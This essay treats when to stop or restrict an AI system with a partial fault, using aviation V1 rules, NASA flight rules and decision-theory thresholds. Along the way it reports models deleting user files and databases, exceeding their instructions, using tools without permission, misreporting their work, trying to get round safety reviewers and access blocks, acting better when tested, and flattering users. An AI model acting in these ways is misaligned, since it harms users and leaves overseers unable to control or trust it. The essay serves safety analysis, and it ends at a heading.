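# Deciding under time pressure whether to keep using an AI system with a partial fault

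## What the decision is and why it is hard

A partial fault leaves a system working, but worse than intended or only under some conditions. For example, a robotaxi may drive well except near roadworks, or a new version of a coding assistant may do good work but occasionally do more than its user asked for. The operator, meaning the person or organisation running the system, must then decide whether to carry on or stop, which pilots call a go/no-go decision. There is usually little time, and the operator does not yet know how bad the fault is. Engineers and psychologists have studied decisions of this kind for decades, mostly in aviation, nuclear power and driving. Much, but not all, of what they learned is relevant to AI systems.

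### A fault that leaves the system running

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes faults, errors and failures. A fault is the cause, such as a wrong line of code. An error is the part of the system's state that has gone wrong as a result, and a failure occurs when users stop receiving correct service. If only some of a system's functions fail, this is called a partial failure, and it may leave the system in a degraded mode, in which it runs slower or offers only some of its services. An operator looking at a first odd output seldom knows what caused it, so it makes sense to use "partial fault" for both the cause and its effects.

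A total failure settles most of the question, because everyone can see that the system has stopped and nobody has to argue for stopping it. Partial faults are harder to spot. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes the problem in large cloud computing systems, where a component often keeps running but runs badly. Automatic failure detectors may miss the fault even while it disrupts the applications that depend on the component.

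Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes such faults in Claude, its language model. From August 5, 2025, a routing bug sent about 0.8% of requests for one version, Sonnet 4, to servers set up for much longer inputs, and the answers got worse. Users complained, but the company could not tell these complaints from normal variation in feedback. On August 29, a routine change in how it spread traffic over its servers aggravated the bug, and in the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Most users still saw nothing wrong, so the reports contradicted one another, and two other bugs had meanwhile appeared with different symptoms. The company's own evaluations did not detect the drop in quality. It deployed a fix for the routing on September 4.

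A system with a partial fault still works, so everybody can see the harm in stopping it: users lose the service and somebody else has to do the work. The harm from continuing is only possible, and people may dispute it. In July 2026 developers reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, a new OpenAI model, had deleted their files and in one case a whole production database. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol users report missing files, deleted databases* (2026), it was too early to say how widespread the incidents were, and there was no statistically reliable evidence that the model was at fault. Meanwhile, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was calling the growth in its use "insane". But The Decoder's *OpenAI admits it "didn't get everything quite right" with ChatGPT Work launch* pointed out that the company had itself documented a comparable case in the model's system card, the safety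 document that accompanies a release. A handful of alarming posts cannot establish how often a fault occurs, and fast growth in use is no evidence that it is rare.

### Four options, two errors

"Stop or go" is a simplification. Take the robotaxi company whose cars misread roadworks. It has four options:

- Continue. The cars run as before while engineers watch the fault.
- Continue with restrictions. The company keeps its cars away from roadworks, or off a whole class of road, as Waymo has done with freeways.
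- Hand over to a fallback, which is whatever does the work once the system is off: a person, an older version or a simpler system. OpenAI took this course in April 2025, when an update made its GPT-4o model flatter users. As Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) tells it, the company released the update late one week and had put everyone back on an older version by the following Tuesday.
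- Stop, with nothing in the system's place. Avižienis and colleagues call this a shutdown, an intentional halt by someone with the authority to order it.

Stopping or handing over control is not always the safe choice. A car that stops in a live lane creates a new hazard, and a fallback may not be ready to take over. *The Need to Update Design and Certification Performance Standards for Operator Intervention*, by Sherry and Bashatah, gives the example of Air France flight 447. Its airspeed sensors froze intermittently, the readings disagreed, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had to take control at night, over the ocean, in a storm, while receiving a stream of error messages.

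So an operator can make a needless stop, which is stopping when continuing would have been better, or a missed stop, which is continuing when stopping would have been better. Each error is defined by comparing the choice with its alternative, so the outcome alone doesn't show whether the operator made one. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, notes in its *Pilot Guide to Takeoff Safety* that even a "successful" decision, one that leads to no injury or damage, may not have been the best one available.

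Wrong decisions are hard to count because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. In 2025, while dealing with several bugs, Anthropic suspected that one of them, in the code that picks the next word, also affected Sonnet 4. Its engineers searched extensively and could not reproduce the bug on that model, but they withdrew the suspected code change as a precaution. The withdrawal was unnecessary if the bug never affected Sonnet 4, but no one can say for sure whether it did.

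A rule that reduces either needless stops or missed stops usually increases the other. Suppose a system gives 100 warnings a year, and 10 of them come from faults that justify stopping. An operator who stops at every warning misses none of these faults but makes 90 needless stops. If the operator instead waits for a second sign, which appears in 8 of the 10 serious cases and 9 of the 90 harmless ones, needless stops fall from 90 to 9 and missed stops rise from none to 2. These numbers are illustrative, but the same trade-off occurs whenever someone changes the threshold for stopping while the evidence stays the same. Better evidence can reduce both errors at once, but the fault remains active while the operator collects it.

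### The time budget

Each action has its own time budget, which runs from the first sign of a fault to the last moment at which the action still works. OpenAI could have withdrawn GPT-5.6 Sol at any point that July, but a warning to make backups would have come too late for the developer who had already lost a database.

Carmakers use a similar idea. ISO 26262, the safety standard for the electronics in cars, defines a "fault tolerant time interval" as the minimum time from the occurrence of a fault to a possible hazardous event. The interval starts when the fault occurs, so a driver who notices late has already lost part of it. Engineers can record exactly when a fault occurred, but according to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024), they use subjective judgement to decide when the hazard begins, which marks the end of the interval.

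The operator has to detect that something is wrong, judge what it is and how serious it is, choose an option, and act, all within the time available. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, bases its method for estimating human error on the same four steps, which it calls detection, understanding, decisionmaking and action execution, and adds coordination where several teams have to work together. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, takes nearly the same four from earlier work by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens and uses them to ask how much of each a machine should do. Judging is worth keeping separate from choosing, because a doctor may know exactly what is wrong with a diagnostic tool and still not know whether the ward can manage without it.

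The NRC's method also distinguishes two ways to fail. People may get a step wrong, with probability *P<sub>c</sub>*. Or the action may take longer than the time available, with probability *P<sub>t</sub>*. The overall probability of failure is then

$$P = 1 - (1 - P_c)(1 - P_t)$$

If an operator has a 5% chance of making a mistake and a 20% chance of running out of time, the action fails in 24% of cases. Taking longer to judge may reduce mistakes but make running out of time more likely. Averages are little help because both the time needed and the time available vary between occasions, even for the same person following the same procedure. Sherry and Bashatah therefore want regulators to consider the full distribution of times, and to approve a system only if operators would finish too late in fewer than 0.1% of cases.

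What a person can do about a fault depends on how much time they have. A driver whose car suddenly hands back control has only seconds, and sometimes less. Sherry and Bashatah examined crashes of cars with automated functions, including ten rear-end collisions with usable data. In seven of the ten, no intervention could have worked because the car was going too fast or the obstacle appeared too late, and avoiding the crash would have required braking harder than 0.7 g. In the other three, the driver could have avoided the crash by braking harder.

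A hospital has longer to decide. If nurses on a morning shift notice a triage model ranking one group of patients too low, they have minutes to start checking those patients by hand, and perhaps some hours to decide whether to switch the model off before the evening's admissions. A fault can easily last longer than that. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, notes one that affected two other Claude models for 56.5 hours.

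A company deciding whether to release a new model has days, and it spends most of them judging and choosing. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). The model had gone beyond what people asked of it and obscured what it had done (Hale, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, 2026). OpenAI was in an easier position than with GPT-4o the year before because no customer yet depended on the new model.

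### The takeoff as a model case

An aircraft crew can face the same kind of decision during takeoff, on a runway of known length. If a warning light comes on or an engine falters as the aircraft accelerates, the crew can abandon the takeoff while still on the ground, which is called a rejected takeoff, or continue into the air and deal with the fault there.

The speed that separates these choices is V1, the highest speed at which the pilot can begin to stop and still halt on the runway. Under the legal definition in *Abbreviations and symbols*, part of the eCFR, the online text of US federal regulations, V1 is also the lowest speed at which the pilot can continue after the most critical engine fails and still reach the required height within the takeoff distance. The FAA's guide gives that height as 35 feet at the end of the runway.

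One speed can work for both stopping and taking off because planners trade it against weight. With a higher V1, the aircraft is going faster when the engine fails, so it can be heavier and still climb away. But a higher V1 also leaves less runway to stop on, so the aircraft must be lighter to stop in time. The two weight limits meet at the V1 where stopping and continuing the takeoff require the same distance, and this V1 allows the greatest takeoff weight for the runway. The FAA calls this the balanced field, and crews typically receive this V1.

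Many pilots call V1 the "decision speed". The FAA warns against the name in its guide, because a pilot who starts deciding only at V1 will start braking above it, and will then almost certainly overrun the runway if the aircraft is at the greatest weight for that runway. The pilot has to decide before V1. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), V1 must be at least the speed at which the engine fails plus the speed the aircraft gains while the pilot recognises the failure and takes the first action to stop, which the FAA says takes at least one second. The name is still in use, and the Flight Safety Foundation has mocked the FAA and accident investigators in several countries for using it in their own publications.

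Albright, a pilot who writes about flight procedures, recalls a refresher course at which the instructor asked a student what he would do if several red warnings appeared at V1, the latest speed at which a pilot can begin to abort a takeoff. The student said he would read them, because he had two seconds. In fact, he had no time left. For the Gulfstream V, a business jet, the manufacturer assumes a reaction time of 1.25 seconds, all of it before V1. In Albright's worked example, V1 is 130 knots, and the official stopping distance includes a margin of 439 feet, the distance the jet covers in two seconds at that speed. A pilot who begins to stop two seconds late is going about 10 knots faster and needs about 500 feet more, which exceeds the margin. The brakes also have to absorb about 15% more energy.

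The basic rule is therefore to stop only before V1 and to continue after it. The FAA allows a pilot to stop after V1 only if the pilot has reason to conclude that the aircraft is unsafe or unable to fly. Before V1, a pilot may stop but does not have to do so for every fault. According to SKYbrary's *Rejected Takeoff*, an entry in an aviation safety reference, there is general agreement that stopping gets riskier as the speed approaches V1, and crews at high speed usually reject a takeoff only for a major malfunction such as an engine failure or fire.

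The FAA advises pilots to treat V1 as a limit however much runway seems to remain. A lightly loaded aircraft on a long runway could stop safely from above V1, but few airlines give their crews the figures for this. The rule prevents some stops that would have worked, but a crew can apply it in a second. Even so, in more than half of the recorded overruns, the crew began to stop after V1.

Much of the evidence on go/no-go decisions comes from aviation because takeoffs are alike and numerous, with about 430 million by Western-built jets up to the end of 2003. Investigators can judge whether a crew acted in time by using V1, the speed worked out in advance beyond which stopping is no longer an option, and cockpit recorders help them reconstruct what happened. But when a crew continues with a warning light on and lands without trouble, the airline rarely reports it to anyone outside, so the records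 omit most good decisions to continue. Each finding about pilots also needs a separate argument before it can be applied to people running AI systems. Sherry and Bashatah doubt that some of the old assumptions still hold even for pilots, such as the three-second reaction time in flight-test guidance, which goes back to a 1968 circular, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. AI operators seldom have a fixed limit like V1. Claude's answers, for example, got worse for a month without passing any such point. A result about how quickly people recognise an unexpected warning may well apply to a safety driver in a robotaxi, but it has little bearing on a company that has a week to decide on a rollback.

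## Writing the stopping rules before the operation starts

A crew that loses an engine just before V1 has about a second to act. That is enough only because someone calculated V1 before the aircraft left the gate. Similarly, written stopping rules for other faults let people do the hard reasoning when nobody is hurried, and when engineers can look up data, disagree with each other and consult the people who will bear the risk. They also settle the answer before anyone has much to lose by it. When a manager agrees in March to withdraw a model at a certain error rate, she isn't yet facing the angry customers she may face in June. But the people who write a rule know less about the eventual fault than the person who has to deal with it.

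### What may be broken at departure

An airliner has so many parts that airlines would cancel many flights if every one had to work. The minimum equipment list sets out which items may be out of order at departure, for how long and under what restrictions.

The manufacturer proposes a master list for the aircraft type, and the regulator approves it. Each airline then writes its own list, which may be stricter than the master list but never looser. When a pilot or mechanic finds a fault before departure, they look up the item in the airline's list. The entry gives the number installed, the number that must work, and any conditions, such as a mechanic disconnecting or securing the part or the crew flying differently. The mechanic labels the item as inoperative, and the airline then has a limited time to repair it. Under the US system, the limit is 3 calendar days for a category B item, 10 for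 category C and 120 for category D, not counting the day of discovery. Category A items each have their own limit. If the airline misses the deadline, the aircraft stays on the ground unless the airline has authority to extend the deadline.

An airliner can usually take off with a broken weather radar if forecasters expect no thunderstorms along the route. The fault narrows the conditions in which the aircraft is approved to fly. In automated driving, the conditions for which a system is approved are called its operational design domain.

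The list omits parts that an aircraft obviously needs, such as the wings and the rudder. Anything else that affects airworthiness and is not on the list must also work, so an aircraft with an unlisted fault stays on the ground by default. Several permitted faults may together make an aircraft unsafe, so the FAA expects airlines to consider how broken items interact and how much extra work they create for the crew. A captain may also refuse to fly an aircraft even when the list permits all its faults.

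### Launch criteria and flight rules

NASA has separate rules for before and after a launch. The rules for before, called launch commit criteria, are the conditions for going ahead with a countdown, and many of them set a limit on something measurable. NASA's weather criteria for crewed Falcon 9 launches rule out a launch if the sustained wind at 162 feet above the pad exceeds 30 miles an hour. With some exceptions, they also rule out a launch for 30 minutes after lightning within 10 nautical miles of the pad or the flight path. Because the wind limit is already set, a launch director who reads 31 miles an hour does not have to judge during the countdown whether the rocket would survive it.

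NASA's flight rules for the space shuttle covered the mission itself. Their preface describes them as decisions planned in advance, to reduce the reasoning controllers have to do on the spot when something goes wrong. In April 1997 one of the three fuel cells that powered the shuttle Columbia showed an irregular voltage. One fuel cell could supply enough electricity for orbit and landing, but the flight rules required all three to work well, so that the crew had backups on the way down. NASA ended the mission, which was planned for nearly 16 days, after four days and flew it again that July with the same crew. Columbia might well have completed the first flight safely, but when NASA wrote the rules it had accepted some needless stops of this kind in return for a lower risk of losing a crew.

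They also printed the reasons under each rule. A controller who knows why a limit exists is more likely to notice a case it doesn't fit.

### Fewer reasons to stop as speed rises

The right response to a given fault changes within seconds during a takeoff, so airlines divide the run by speed. Boeing's procedure for the 737 sets the dividing speed at 80 knots. Below that speed, the captain stops for any system failure, unusual noise or vibration, burst tyre, slow acceleration or open side window. Between 80 knots and V1, the captain stops only for a fire or fire warning, an engine failure, a warning of windshear ahead, or a sign that the aircraft is unsafe or unable to fly. Airbus sets its dividing speed at 100 knots.

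Stopping a takeoff is riskier at high speed, mostly because the energy the brakes must absorb grows with the square of the speed. They absorb about three times as much in a stop from 140 knots as in one from 80. Some faults also make stopping harder. A burst tyre weakens the braking, so a crew at high speed does better to take off and land later on a runway of their choice. According to the FAA's guide, about three-quarters of rejected takeoffs begin at 80 knots or less and only about 2% above 120 knots, but those few account for most of the overruns. Many aircraft also suppress minor warnings at high speed so that the crew does not have to consider them.

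This rule applies only partly to AI. Stopping a model becomes more disruptive as more people depend on it, but the harm from continuing also grows with the number of users, so a large rollout is no reason to tolerate more faults. The rule fits better when an AI agent is halfway through moving a database, because an abrupt halt may leave the data split between two places and finishing the step may be safer. The operator can allow a stop for any oddity before the first irreversible action, then only for serious faults until the agent reaches the next safe stopping point.

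### The Apollo 11 alarms

In early July 1969, less than two weeks before the launch of Apollo 11, flight controllers in Houston rehearsed the Moon landing. During the simulated descent, the instructors set off computer alarm 1201. Steve Bales, the controller responsible for the lander's guidance, had no rule for it and called for an abort, and the flight director, Gene Kranz, agreed. At the debriefing, the chief instructor, Richard Koos, told the team they should have landed, because the guidance still worked even though the computer was overloaded. Kranz tells the story in his memoir, *Failure Is Not an Option* (2000).

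Kranz then had Bales's group decide how to respond to each alarm the computer could raise. Jack Garman, a young engineer who supported Bales from a back room, recalled in a 2001 interview for NASA's oral history project that he wrote the responses by hand and kept the sheet under the plexiglass on his desk. For 1201 and the related 1202, the response was to continue as long as the alarm did not keep recurring and the guidance remained sound.

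On July 20, about five minutes into the real descent and about 33,000 feet above the Moon, the computer raised a 1202 alarm. Neil Armstrong asked Houston for a reading on it. Garman knew the code from the list and told Bales, who told Kranz that they could continue if it didn't recur too often. Charlie Duke, the astronaut who spoke to the crew, passed on the "go" 27 seconds after Armstrong's first report, according to NASA's transcript. Four more alarms followed, three of them 1202s. The other was a 1201 at about 3,000 feet, and Houston gave a "go" within seconds because it was the same type of alarm. The lander touched down about seven minutes after the first alarm.

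NASA worked out the cause afterwards. The computer began a new round of guidance calculations every two seconds, but a radar that the crew did not need for landing was feeding it meaningless signals, which used up about 15% of its time. The rounds therefore overlapped until no working memory was free for a new job. The programmers at MIT had designed the computer to respond to an overload by raising the alarm, restarting, and resuming only the essential jobs, so in effect the lander finished the descent in a degraded mode. Buzz Aldrin noticed that the alarm tended to appear when he called up a particular display, and Houston offered to watch that number for him.

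Even with the list, Bales had to judge from only minutes of data whether the guidance was sound. But the list meant he did not have to work out during the descent what an overloaded computer could still do.

### A procedure for an AI system

The operator of an AI system can build a similar list, starting with foreseeable faults. Each fault should be described by what someone would observe, because the cause is usually unknown at first. Past incidents and complaints about earlier versions are good sources of examples. Each fault then needs a trigger specific enough that two people reading the same logs would agree on whether it has been met, such as "more than 15% of changes fail their tests on two days running" rather than "serious quality problems".

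The next entry is what the system may still do once the trigger is met, and for how long, since a temporary restriction without a time limit can easily become permanent. The rules must also name who decides. This should be a role that is always filled, such as the engineer on call, because a committee may take longer to assemble than the time budget allows. Finally, the rules need a default for faults that are not on the list.

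Suppose a company lets an AI agent write code, change files and run commands on its servers. Its list might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Fault | Trigger | What the agent may still do | Time limit | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes or deletes files outside its task | One confirmed case | Read files and propose changes, which people apply | 3 days, then return to the older version | Engineer on call |
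| Misreports its work | Logs contradict its summary in more than 2 of 100 sampled tasks | Work as before, but a person checks every summary against the log | 10 days, then return to the older version | Head of engineering |
| Writes worse code | More than 15% of changes fail their tests on two days running | Routine tasks only | 10 days, then return to the older version | Head of engineering |
| Tries to get round an access block | One confirmed attempt | Nothing; the older version takes over | Immediate | Engineer on call |
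| Anything else | Behaviour that nobody can explain within 30 minutes | Read files and propose changes | 24 hours, then stop unless the head of engineering writes a new rule | Engineer on call |

A single case is enough to trigger the first row because a deleted file may be gone for good. The misreporting rule uses a sample and a margin because a log and a summary can disagree for innocent reasons. The rules allow no degraded mode for an agent that tries to get round a block, because any restriction would depend on the kind of barrier it has just tried to evade.

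The company should also rehearse the list. The controllers in Houston discovered the gap in their rules during a lander simulation, when instructors set off an alarm the controllers could not interpret.

### Two release decisions at OpenAI

A stopping rule is easiest to apply at release, because the older version is still running. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a release for which the company had no suitable rule. Before it updated GPT-4o in April 2025, the standard evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and the company tracked faults such as hallucination and deception mainly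 to measure progress. It therefore released the update on the basis of the favourable evaluations and trial results, despite the testers' concerns.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was flattering people and, worse, validating doubts and encouraging impulsive actions. Late that night the company quickly reduced the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began a full return to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours because engineers had to keep the service stable.

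OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and changed its rules. Behaviour problems can now block a release, even when the only evidence is a tester's impression and the user trials look good. This rule would have stopped the update. Whether it is a good rule in general depends on how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine, and OpenAI's account includes no figure for this.

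In late September 2026 OpenAI faced a similar choice over GPT-6.1 Astra, the model that overstepped its instructions and misreported its work, and decided the other way. It had planned to release the model in October. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that the model used outside tools and services without asking permission. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Irish Times. However, it was less "lazy" than earlier models, meaning less inclined to give up when a task became difficult. CBS News reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between avoiding laziness and staying within scope. A model that keeps going when it meets obstacles is also more likely to bypass deliberate restrictions.

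This time the misgivings matched criteria that the company was already testing for. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model now needs a safety review before it can move from research to internal use and from there to the public. Better rules are one possible explanation. Another is that OpenAI had far more to lose from a release that went wrong than it did in 2025. Its models had broken into another company, Hugging Face, that summer, and its chief executive was publicly calling for slower development.

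The day after withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, a smaller model priced at a fifth of GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*. OpenAI's case for its safety, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper AI model with near-flagship performance*, was that it respected restrictions more reliably than its predecessor, GPT-6 Sol, and never tried to bypass an automated safety reviewer. Digital Trends' *OpenAI's new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* reports that the failure rate in a stress test of safety during computer use fell from 17.4% to 4.3%, and the rate of attempts to get round a warning fell from 64.4% to 23.5%. GPT-6 Astra, the larger model already on sale, did better on both, at 2.4% and 17.4%.

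These are large improvements, but a model that tries to get round a warning in almost a quarter of test cases could still fail a fixed limit. A rule that compares each model only with its predecessor is easy to apply and helps an operator choose between the two, but it can't establish whether either is safe enough for a particular job.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, nearly two months after scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra "to establish stronger safeguards", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's reasons for the release from its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, and OpenAI had added monitoring and containment. However, it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting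 on its work, and misreporting was one of the reasons OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. An outsider who doesn't know what limit OpenAI applied to the two models cannot tell whether the new one met the original limit or OpenAI changed the limit.

Testing before release also leaves time for repairs. SecureBio (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* that its biosecurity testers received the model on October 26. Four days later, they reported that an early variant, with an outer layer of filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help evading screening. OpenAI supplied updated versions on November 6, and the model then refused every such request.

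### Faults that nobody foresaw

Critics of written rules object that nobody can list a fault that has never happened, and new AI models keep producing new faults. The Apollo 12 launch is a good example for them. On November 14, 1969, lightning struck the rocket twice in the first minute after liftoff, and much of the data reaching Houston stopped making sense. John Aaron, the controller for the electrical system, remembered seeing the same pattern in a test about a year earlier and told the crew which switch to move. He had no rule for this and relied on memory and thorough knowledge of the system.

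A stopping rule can cover a fault with an unforeseen cause if the rule describes the fault's effect. When Bales decided that the Apollo 11 landing could continue despite the alarms, nobody in Houston knew that the radar was causing them. The controllers could decide because they knew what the alarms meant for the landing. Similarly, an agent that deletes the wrong files meets the first trigger in the table whether the cause is a bad update, a misleading instruction or something new. But somebody must first think of the effect and find a way to measure it. OpenAI's published principles for its models already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, but the company still released the update because none of its tests measured sycophancy.

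A default rule can catch some of the faults that the specific rules miss. OpenAI would have held the GPT-4o update if its rule had been to hold any update that made its expert testers uneasy until someone could explain why. Such a default also causes more needless stops. Before a release, a needless stop delays the update by a few days, so the default can be strict. Once people depend on a system, a needless stop does more harm, so under the rules in the table, an unexplained fault restricts the agent for a day instead of shutting it down at once.

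Defaults do not help if nobody notices the fault, and an AI system, unlike an aircraft, may behave better under test than in use. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs than before that the model recognises when it is being tested. A model that behaves better under test may score below the trigger even though its conduct in use would exceed it. As thezvi points out, even an unchanged score may then hide a decline. Triggers based on logs from real use are less exposed to this problem, but they work only after release.

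People can also revise the list after each surprise. NASA tightened its launch criteria for lightning after Apollo 12, and OpenAI made bad behaviour a reason to block a launch after the GPT-4o episode. Revision is probably the best long-run answer to the objection, though it doesn't help whoever meets a fault first. It also lets people loosen a rule just when it becomes inconvenient.

Before the space shuttle Challenger was lost in January 1986, NASA had placed a formal constraint on shuttle launches because hot gas was eroding the seals in the booster rockets. The manager responsible waived it for flight after flight, including Challenger's last. The presidential commission on the accident found that NASA had no system to ensure that all levels of management considered such waivers.

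AI companies have begun to face the same problem with their largest risks. Twelve of them published safety frameworks after a summit in Seoul in 2024, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), and lawmakers increasingly rely on these documents to hold the companies to account. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to having sufficient safeguards before it deploys any model with "High" capability in areas such as cyberattacks. In August 2026, as its models approached or crossed these thresholds, OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It was also pausing some of its training, so it seems to have been tightening its commitments rather than escaping them. Anthropic, by contrast, withdrew a commitment in February 2026 to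 pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

A vague rule can fail even if nobody rewrites it. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused the company of omitting safeguards that its own framework required. Fortune (2026) reported that the dispute was partly about whether the model was autonomous enough for the extra measures to apply. A critic at another group, Encode, took OpenAI to be saying that the criteria were ambiguous, but did not think they were. The Midas Project argued that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. If a company defines "autonomous" with a number in advance, the number may be wrong, but the company can check the model against it before launch.

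## Setting the threshold from costs, probabilities and time left

Every stopping rule contains a limit that somebody had to choose. In the invented table for the coding agent, the company restricts the agent when more than 15% of its changes fail their tests, but it could as easily have chosen 5% or 30%. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, gives a way to derive such limits from the cost of each error and the probability that the fault is real. The basic mathematics is simple, but estimating those costs and probabilities is much harder.

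### The one-step rule

Imagine a drone that is inspecting a power line when a warning appears. The operator can abort the mission and call the drone home, or let it continue. Five quantities matter:

- *p*, the probability that the fault is real
- *M*, the cost of aborting, which is mainly the lost mission
- *L*, the cost of a crash
- *q<sub>c</sub>*, the probability of a crash if the fault is real and the drone continues
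- *q<sub>a</sub>*, the probability of a crash if the fault is real and the drone aborts, which is above zero because the drone still has to fly home

To keep the sums short, assume that a drone without a fault never crashes, and ignore the value of the mission that a crash also destroys. The expected loss is the average loss over many such occasions. It is *pq<sub>c</sub>L* for continuing and *M* + *pq<sub>a</sub>L* for aborting, so aborting is better when

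$$p > \frac{M}{(q_c - q_a)L}$$

The threshold is the cost of aborting divided by the expected crash loss that aborting prevents when the fault is real. Suppose aborting costs 10, a crash costs 100, and a real fault gives a crash probability of 0.4 if the drone continues and 0.1 if it aborts. The threshold is then 10 / (0.3 × 100), or about 0.33, so the operator should call the drone home if the fault is more than 33% likely to be real. The threshold rises with the cost of aborting and falls with the cost of a crash. If aborting doesn't reduce the crash risk, it isn't justified even when the fault is certain.

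Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the classic threshold as 1 / (1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* is the net harm of treating a healthy one. For the drone, aborting when the fault is real prevents a loss of 30 but loses 10, so *B* is 20. Aborting when there is no fault loses 10, so *H* is 10, and the threshold is again one-third.

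They also warn against counting the same risk twice, which happens when people define a disease by the outcome that the treatment should prevent. An operator makes this mistake by defining "a real fault" as one that will bring the drone down, then multiplying its probability by the probability of a crash. An operator who already knows that the drone has a defect only needs to estimate how dangerous it is. Aborting removes three-quarters of the crash risk, so aborting is worthwhile once the risk of continuing exceeds 10 / (0.75 × 100), or about 13%. A 20% chance of a crash is therefore enough to justify aborting, but a 20% chance that the fault is real is not enough on its own, because a real fault may not cause a crash.

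The rule also covers an AI agent that must either act on its own judgement or ask a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, assume that asking always prevents the error, so *q<sub>c</sub>* is 1 and *q<sub>a</sub>* is 0. If a wrong action is four times as bad as asking, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 75% sure. They gave eight language models tasks such as predicting loan approvals, told them how accurate a prediction was likely to be, and estimated the accuracy at which each model was as likely to act as to ask. This ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to more than 100% for two other models, which tended to ask whatever accuracy they were told. None of the eight was among the strongest models of its time. The thresholds varied widely even within model families, so a company that swaps one model for another may change its stopping threshold without knowing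 it.

### What one alarm is worth

The operator also needs a value for *p*. Suppose 2% of drones have a fault at this point in the flight, and the alarm sounds for 90% of drones with a fault and 5% of those without one. The table shows these rates applied to 1,000 flights.

| | Flights with a fault | Flights without | Probability of a fault | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any alarm | 20 | 980 | 0.02 | Continue |
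| After one alarm | 18 | 49 | 0.27 | Continue |
| After two independent alarms | 16.2 | 2.45 | 0.87 | Abort |

The drone is probably fine, even though a fairly accurate alarm has sounded. Healthy drones outnumber faulty ones by 49 to 1, so even a small false alarm rate produces more false alarms than true ones. With *p* at 0.27, the expected loss is 10.7 for continuing and 12.7 for aborting.

Each alarm multiplies the odds of a fault by 18, which is 0.90 divided by 0.05. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) uses the same calculation for an AI agent that watches for signs of its own failure and may hand the task to a stronger model. The paper works with the logarithm of the odds, so each new sign adds to or subtracts from a running total. The method is this simple only if errors in successive readings are unrelated. Shaikh calls that an idealisation, because real signals from a language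 model are correlated.

### Whether to wait for a second reading

After one alarm, the operator might wait for another reading before deciding. We assume for now that waiting adds no loss. The second reading will be another alarm 28% of the time. The operator will then abort, and the expected loss will be 18.7 because the fault is probably real and the drone may crash on the way home. The other 72% of the time there is no alarm, the probability of a fault drops to 4%, and the operator continues with an expected loss of 1.5. The probability-weighted average of the two losses is 6.3.

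Continuing at once has an expected loss of 10.7, so waiting for the second reading would reduce the expected loss by about 4.5, before counting any loss from the delay. The operator should wait only if the loss from the delay is less than that reduction.

On average, the second reading leaves the probability of a fault unchanged at 0.27, but it still has value because it sometimes changes the decision. Shaikh compares this to a stock option, which can be worth money even if nobody expects the share price to rise or fall.

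A reading is useful only if it could change the decision. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, therefore give doctors two thresholds for the probability of disease. Doctors should withhold both the test and the treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test only between the two. For the drone, if waiting for a reading causes no loss, the reading is useful when the probability of a fault is between about 3% and 83%. If waiting causes a loss of 2, the range shrinks to between 14% and 65%. If the loss is more than 5.7, the operator should never wait.

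Waiting can also make aborting less effective, because the drone may be farther from home or the defect may have grown. If aborting after the second reading would leave a 30% chance of a crash instead of 10%, even a second alarm would not justify aborting, so the reading is no longer worth waiting for. The time budget for aborting has then effectively run out, even though the operator can still abort.

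Asking a person for a second opinion also has a cost. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) analyses agents that can either keep searching for an answer or ask somebody with limited attention. In one worked example, the agent should ask at once if asking costs 1.5 or less, after three failed searches if it costs 8, and after six if it costs 60. An agent that asks too late may therefore be responding sensibly to a cost that somebody set too high.

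### When two alarms are really one

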